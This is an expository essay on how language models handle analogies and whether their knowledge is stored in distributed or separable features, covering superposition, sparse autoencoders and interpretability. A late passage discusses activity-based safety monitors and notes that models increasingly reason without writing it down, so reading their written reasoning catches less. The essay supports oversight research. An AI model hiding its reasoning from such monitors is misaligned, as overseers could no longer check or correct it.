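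In an earlier version of the reply, posted in 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu list the errors. With code, GPT-4 got 40 of 60 problems right when the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 when two steps apart. It failed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by two steps. In those nine, it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it. It measured the step in the problem it got right. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is what the counting explanation predicts.

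Lewis and Mitchell rejected this explanation because a solver can see that s comes next without knowing that c is the 24th letter, and because Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to avoid arithmetic. They had also checked that the models understood the new alphabets. In alphabets with reordered letters, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one 97 percent of the time.

These results are compatible, because naming the next letter is a different task from working out how two letters are related. To name the letter after c, a model can find c in the list and copy the letter that follows. The pair of attention heads that continues A B C A B with C could do this. In the analogy, the model first has to work out that "next" is the relation between t and n. GPT-4 could apply a named step but could rarely identify one itself. It is reasonable to call this a counting problem when the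 letters are two steps apart, but when they are adjacent it looks more like a failure to extract the relation, which is part of solving an analogy.

Evidence from other models also counts against a purely numerical explanation. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave short letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. They presented the same puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list of keyboard symbols.

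| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 could name the letters or symbols before and after a given one about equally well in all three lists, but its accuracy on the analogies fell. Llama's accuracy on both tasks fell together, so errors in counting or lookup may explain its failures on the analogies.

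The models had no trouble with rules that repeat a letter, even in the symbol list. Repetition doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet, and it resembles the ABA patterns for which Yang and colleagues found heads that act like variables. The models did have trouble with "previous" and "two after", which they can apply only by using an order they have just read. Stevenson and colleagues connect this to the finding that models have no common code for "previous" and "next". Children also did worst on the puzzle that used "previous", with 38 percent right, so some of the difficulty comes from the rule itself.

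### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

The best current models score higher than the human participants did on this test. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 problems each from the benchmark that Webb and colleagues used in their reply.

| Model | Letters one step apart | Letters two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
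| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, from the earlier study | not given | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human average on the harder problems. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 percent of the easier problems even at its lowest reasoning setting. Some language models can therefore now handle a scrambled alphabet, though not every recent model does this well.

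Some of the remaining errors may not be failures of analogy. Several models did worst at repairing a sequence, which in the ordinary alphabet would look like b f g h i → e f g h i. The intended rule is to replace the letter that breaks the order, but "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example. In the 2024 version of the reply, GPT-4 with code got all ten repair problems wrong when the letters were two steps apart, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. On the same kind of problem, Qwen scored 3 percent and GLM 7 percent. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer and did not classify the errors.

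Newer models could also have seen the scrambled alphabet in training, because Hodel and West published their problems in 2023 and Long and colleagues used only one alphabet. Webb and colleagues ruled this out for GPT-4 by inventing a second alphabet, on which it did equally well, but Long and colleagues didn't run a similar check. Memorized answers wouldn't easily explain why accuracy varies so much between tasks, but testing the models on a new alphabet would easily settle the question.

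### Distant domains

Letter strings change the symbols but keep the same kind of problem. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) tried to test analogies between more distant domains, using 200 puzzles that represent real things as coloured grids. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and both become cold water that fills the same number of cells. The solver sees three to five examples and must produce the next grid.

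Undergraduates got 58 percent of their answers exactly right, or 69 percent ignoring small slips. At least two students solved 93.5 percent of the puzzles. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 48 percent, or 51 percent ignoring small slips. These scores understate the gap, because each person had one attempt, while a model got credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

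It's not clear that the gap concerns analogy. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 7 percent of the grids, although it did as well as GPT-5.2 when McGovern and colleagues asked both to recognize analogous stories. It may have had trouble drawing grids, or reasoned too little, since Chen and colleagues left each model on its default setting. A solver can also succeed without using the analogy. One puzzle represents Kepler's second law, which states that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but anyone who notices that the number of purple cells stays constant can solve it without thinking of planets.

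Still, finding the analogy seemed to help. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro named the right analogy every time and solved 67 percent, while GPT-5.2 never named it and solved none. This is a correlation within one small category, but finding the analogy and solving the puzzle were also moderately associated in people.

### Stories

Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, summarize previous studies in which earlier models performed as well as people when analogous stories were alike on the surface, but often did worse than chance when the stories shared a plot but not a subject.

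McGovern and colleagues' results suggest that this is out of date for the strongest models. In one of their pairs, a business owner looks back without regret on a hard start, and a young presenter grows stronger with each setback. The candidates included true analogues with different subjects and false ones with similar subjects, so models could not rely on surface likeness alone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each ranked a true analogue above a false one 89 percent of the time. The researchers had dropped the usual format of one true and one false candidate because it proved trivially easy. They did not test people or report distant analogies separately, so their result doesn't show that these models match people on the hardest cases.

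These stories are only a few sentences long. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that larger models did better on an earlier benchmark, but size helped less as stories got longer. The best current models may be able to match the plots of long stories, but this is much less certain than their ability to solve letter-string analogies.

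### What a correct answer reveals

A program can answer an analogy correctly while ignoring its structure. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that picks the candidate whose overall embedding is closest to the source story's. On the 18 stories that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were tested on, it scored 78 percent, compared with 85 percent for people. Its errors did not tend to fall on the stories people found hard (the correlation was −0.03).

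Lewis and Mitchell had noticed why such a shortcut might work. In one source story, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to check, but can't afford them. The correct match follows the source story almost sentence for sentence, while the wrong candidate doesn't. The 78 percent is therefore a better baseline for these stories than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

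Scrambled alphabets rule out this shortcut, because no learned similarity connects c with s. Solving these problems shows that the system can infer a relation from an example and apply it to letters in a new order. It doesn't show whether the activity contains an abstract code for "next", a pointer to a place in the list, or a number. Failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have missed the relation, lost track of its position in the list, or applied another valid rule. Only experiments on the model's internal activity, such as those on how corresponding parts of stories align, can distinguish these possibilities.

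### Answers written out in steps

When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, it has to find and apply the rule within the few runs through the network that produce the answer. Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. A model that reasons first can write down the relation, as Gemma 4 could with the picture puzzles. Once a model has written "t is 9th and n is 10th", the scrambled alphabet puzzle becomes a matter of looking up letter positions and solving a familiar number puzzle.

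Webb and colleagues see this as a strength, because people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and GPT-4 wrote and used code without instructions. This is a good argument that the system as a whole can solve the analogy. It matters less to the question of how networks represent relations, because much of the structure is in the text or the code. The higher scores of 2026 have the same limitation. GPT-5.4 scored ten percentage points higher on the easier letter strings at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but Long and colleagues did not test it with reasoning switched off.

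Explicit structure in text can also help with stories. Khojasteh and colleagues had a language model split each story into events and label each event by its role in the plot, such as struggle, effort or gain. A separate program then matched the events one to one, much as structure-mapping theory proposes. The labels consistently improved the matching, and the combined system did as well as or better than language models that judged the stories directly. A model that writes its own labels could gain the same advantage without aligning the stories in a single run.

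Direct answers are better evidence about the network, but that evidence is mixed. Wessel tested two models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. Given two examples, both models largely solved the problems that required the next letter, but had more trouble when the problem required the previous letter. On previous-letter problems, Gemma produced the correct changed letter only 23.6 percent of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. A model with a fully general rule for moving along a list should do almost equally well in both directions. The difference fits the distributed view better, since training text usually runs through the alphabet forwards. But models easily repeat unfamiliar symbols, which favours the combined view, in which some rules work independently of the symbols they are applied to.

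## Whether knowledge lies in whole patterns or in separable features

Hinton describes a concept as a large pattern of activity, while the researchers who traced "the opposite of small" through Claude worked with features they could name and change one at a time. These accounts of where knowledge lies are mostly compatible, because a feature can itself be a pattern spread over many units. The harder questions are whether a network's activity divides completely into such features, and whether each feature is a single direction.

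### Spread over units, yet separable

Suppose two units together encode how large and how fierce an animal is, with the direction (0.6, 0.8) for largeness and (0.8, −0.6) for fierceness. Both units help represent both features, as with the distributed roles in "John hit Mary", but the dot product of their activity with each direction gives that feature's strength exactly. A later layer can therefore read each feature separately, even though the code is fully distributed over the units.

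Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "distributed" has more than one meaning. To represent four shapes in four colours, a local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A more distributed code can use four neurons for shape and four for colour, or it can give each coloured shape its own on–off pattern over four neurons, which have 2⁴ = 16 such patterns. In a 2023 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah called the first approach composition and the second superposition, and stressed that they generalize very differently. What a network learns about red squares can carry over to red triangles if colour has its own neurons, but there is no reason to expect this if the patterns are arbitrary.

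Hinton's theory has always included composition. The 1986 chapter built its patterns from "microfeatures", and the family-tree network encoded generation and branch of the family in different units. The claim that similar patterns have similar effects also survives the change of vocabulary. If the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the dot product of two activity vectors is

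*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂ + *f*₃*g*₃ + …,

where *f* and *g* are the strengths of each feature in the two vectors. Two apes have similar patterns because they share features, so the inference about onions works the same way under either description.

### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store a third feature if it lets the directions overlap, and this is superposition: more features than dimensions. The most even arrangement of three features puts them 120 degrees apart:

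- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of the activity vector with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

| Features active | Activity vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
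| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature alone comes back perfectly. Two interfere, so each returns at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often the features occur together. If each is active independently with probability *p*, superposition has an average squared error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give A and B directions at right angles and ignore C, which produces an error of 1 whenever C is active, or *p* on average. For features active 1 percent of the time, superposition has an error of about 0.00015, and ignoring C has one of 0.01, about 66 times as much. For features active half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so ignoring C is better.

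Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in small trained networks. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important when all five were usually active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. A version without the step that removes negative values never used superposition. They said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

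A language model has far more dimensions. Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a model can hold many more features than dimensions with little interference between any two. But even slight overlap gives unrelated concepts some similarity, as with A and B above, which have nothing in common but a nonzero dot product. A small similarity between activity vectors therefore need not reflect similar meanings.

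### Overlap that helps

Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a large Wikipedia text. They trained a network to compress each list into a much smaller vector and reconstruct it. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so "December" added to the evidence for "Christmas". The network could barely recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In 81 percent of the test chunks containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction, and a threshold kept the network from wrongly adding "Beatles" to similar chunks that lacked it.

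When the small vector had 200 entries, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters faded at 800 entries but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The arithmetic is similar to that of the family trees. Storing *n* words in separate directions of length 1 requires squared weights that add up to *n*, while using the correlations to fit the words into *m* dimensions requires a sum of only *m*.

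The distributed view relies on this kind of similarity, but the same network also contained accidental similarity. In one network with 800 entries, a linear calculation could recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the step that filters out interference. The dot product between two words' vectors therefore includes both meaningful and accidental overlap. The network is simple and ignores word order, so the proportions could be very different in a language model.

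### How sparse autoencoders find features

Researchers don't know a language model's feature directions in advance. To find them, they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activity vectors. Its encoder turns an activity vector *x* into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, give the typical training objective:

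loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term measures reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Penalizing the number of active features makes training by small adjustments difficult because that number changes in jumps. Some designs therefore penalize the features' total strength instead, and others keep only the *k* strongest features.

The three directions in the last example show why the second term is necessary. Because A + B + C = 0, adding the same amount of all three changes nothing, so the vector (1, 0) can be written as A, 2A + B + C, or 5A + 4B + 4C. All of these reconstruct it perfectly, and only the penalty on active features favors A alone.

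The same term can also make the autoencoder learn a feature that the original code did not have. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), for the pair, because the term then penalises one active feature instead of two. The objective favours short descriptions, but the model may not use the shortest one.

Even so, the method has found features that affect behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even when a user asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories.

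Researchers found millions of other features in the same model, but a readable feature is not always genuine. Beckmann and Queloz list several known problems. In splitting, one feature divides into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for apes might not activate on chimpanzees if they have their own feature. Some features are statistical artifacts, and others fail on text unlike the training data.

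Sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct some of a network's activity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that accounted for more than 85 percent of the variance in its activity. The missing variance, up to 15 percent, could matter, since Lampinen and colleagues' network carried one of its two outputs in about 5 percent of the variance.

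The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the training run. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This would not happen if there were one true list of features and the method reliably found it. Bhalla and colleagues offer a milder explanation, in which different lists describe the same underlying shape equally well.

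### Parallelograms among features

If a model represents concepts as features and relations as directions, the step from a country's feature to its capital's should be the same for different countries, so the features for two countries and their capitals should form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues looked for these parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B, and for trapezoids, in which the two steps are parallel but differ in length. They calculated the difference between every pair of feature vectors and grouped similar differences, expecting each group to correspond to a relation.

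They first searched the features of sparse autoencoders and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activity in its earliest layer, using the word pairs from Todd and colleagues' study of function vectors. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted there too. The largest source of variation in the steps was the difference in the words' lengths, which is unrelated to geography.

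In an invented example that shows how much damage this can do, the first number marks whether a word is a country (0) or a capital (1), and the second is its number of letters.

| Pair | First word | Second word | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland–Bern | (0, 11) | (1, 4) | (1, −7) |
| Cuba–Havana | (0, 4) | (1, 6) | (1, 2) |

The steps have a cosine of −0.82, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Without the second number they are identical.

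Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which word pairs differ a lot between relations but little within each one. This made the groups much tighter and revealed better parallelograms and trapezoids. But the procedure needs labels for which word pairs share a relation, so it favours directions in which those pairs happen to agree. Measuring how much of the improvement is real requires a test on new word pairs. The cleaned-up parallelograms were in the model's early activity, close to the embeddings, so they don't reverse the negative result for the autoencoder's features.

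The finding agrees with Feucht and colleagues' result that the parallelogram rule works better on part of a vector than on the whole. Comparing whole patterns can miss an analogy that comparing the right part would reveal.

Li and colleagues had more success with larger groups of features. Features that were often active in the same stretch of text tended to point in similar directions. Those for mathematics and code formed one such group. Li and colleagues didn't explain why, but the helpful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found would produce this pattern.

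### Circles and curved surfaces

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. A fixed offset can't represent "the next day" all the way around, but how badly addition fails depends on where it starts. Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). For "Monday is to Tuesday as Friday is to ____", the parallelogram rule gives

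Tuesday − Monday + Friday = (0.62, 0.78) − (1, 0) + (−0.90, −0.43) = (−1.28, 0.35).

The nearest day is Thursday, with a cosine of 0.98, while Saturday is almost at a right angle to the result. This happens because the step that leads forward from Monday leads backward on the far side of the circle. The rule correctly gives Wednesday for "Monday is to Tuesday as Tuesday is to ____", because a short stretch of a circle is nearly straight. Analogy by addition can therefore work for nearby days but fail for distant ones, even though the relation is the same, whereas a rotation would work anywhere on the circle.

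The circle can still be separable, even though one direction can't describe it. It lies in a plane, and if that plane is at right angles to the model's other features, researchers can read or change the day without disturbing anything else.

Bhalla and colleagues found more shapes of this kind in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Temperatures, ages and years lay along curves, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface that encoded both hue and lightness. When they moved the activity gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shapes affect the output.

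Sparse autoencoders, which are built on the assumption that features are directions, rebuilt each of these shapes using many more local features than the shape had dimensions. When the shape represented years, for example, one feature might respond to a particular final digit while others responded to the decade. In principle, two features with suitable directions could span the plane of a circle.

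Bhalla and colleagues could not tell from the cosines between feature directions that the features covering days of the week belonged together. They could group them by which features tended to be active together or to exclude one another, though they checked this on only three concepts. If many concepts are spread across features in this way, the directions of individual features are the wrong place to look for parallelograms, which might explain some of the noise in Li and colleagues' first search.

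A circle in the activity may also be unrelated to calculation. In the Wikipedia data that Prieto and colleagues used, January appears more often with February and December than with August. These counts produce a circle of months even without a network, and the trained network's circle came from them. To test what happens when a network must calculate with its features, they trained another to determine, for example, whether one US city is north-west of another. Word counts could not help, because every pair of cities appeared equally often.

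The network learned a map, on which the relation between two cities is the difference between their positions. When Prieto and colleagues removed everything from the city vectors except the directions that encoded position, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 93.2 percent. Removing just those directions instead reduced accuracy to 22.4 percent, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. This is strong causal evidence that a network can answer a question about a relation using a small, separable part of a distributed vector. However, the task was designed to make coordinates useful, and few relations between concepts are as simple as compass directions.

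### A challenge from the neurons themselves

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the assumption that a model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (autumn 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this. Early researchers blamed superposition for a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and he argues that they were wrong. With ordinary improvements to that model's architecture, and no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of packing unrelated things together.

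Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related Goodfire result, in which switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

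Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single job. If it holds up, feed-forward neurons are much closer to a local code than most researchers had thought. The effect on the study of analogy would be limited, because most of the experiments on relations examined the running vector or the outputs of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues explain that nothing encourages features in vectors such as word embeddings to line up with individual units, so features there could still be distributed even if every feed-forward neuron had one job. The neuron that spread from "iy" to "do it yourself" is also a small example of existing connections extending to something related, as Hinton would expect.

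### Full explanation and translation into text

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the work on superposition, changed direction in 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to seek a full understanding of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

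Superposition creates one obstacle to a complete account of a model. When two features have overlapping directions, a weight that serves one also acts slightly on the other. This looks like a connection between the features, although it may serve no purpose in the model. In the example with three features, every pair would appear to have such a connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central problem for explaining a model in general rather than one answer at a time.

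Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. More capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading the written reasoning catches less as a result, so someone has to inspect the activity. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that put activity into words, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The decision is evidence about how hard complete decomposition is with present methods. It isn't evidence that models lack separable features, because a team that needs results within 18 months could reasonably make the same choice whether or not models have them.

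The Jacobian lens is a tool that reads a network's activity without a list of features. Like the relation matrices that Hernandez and colleagues built, it averages the effects of slight changes in an intermediate vector, here over many positions in text. The resulting matrix converts the whole vector into a set of words. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and combines the matrices, mostly discarding the clusters with poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

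Such a lens could show that the concept "opposite" is present halfway through a prompt about hot and cold, but the list of words it produces doesn't show which item fills which role. Like a probe, the lens also can't show by itself that the answer depends on the concept.
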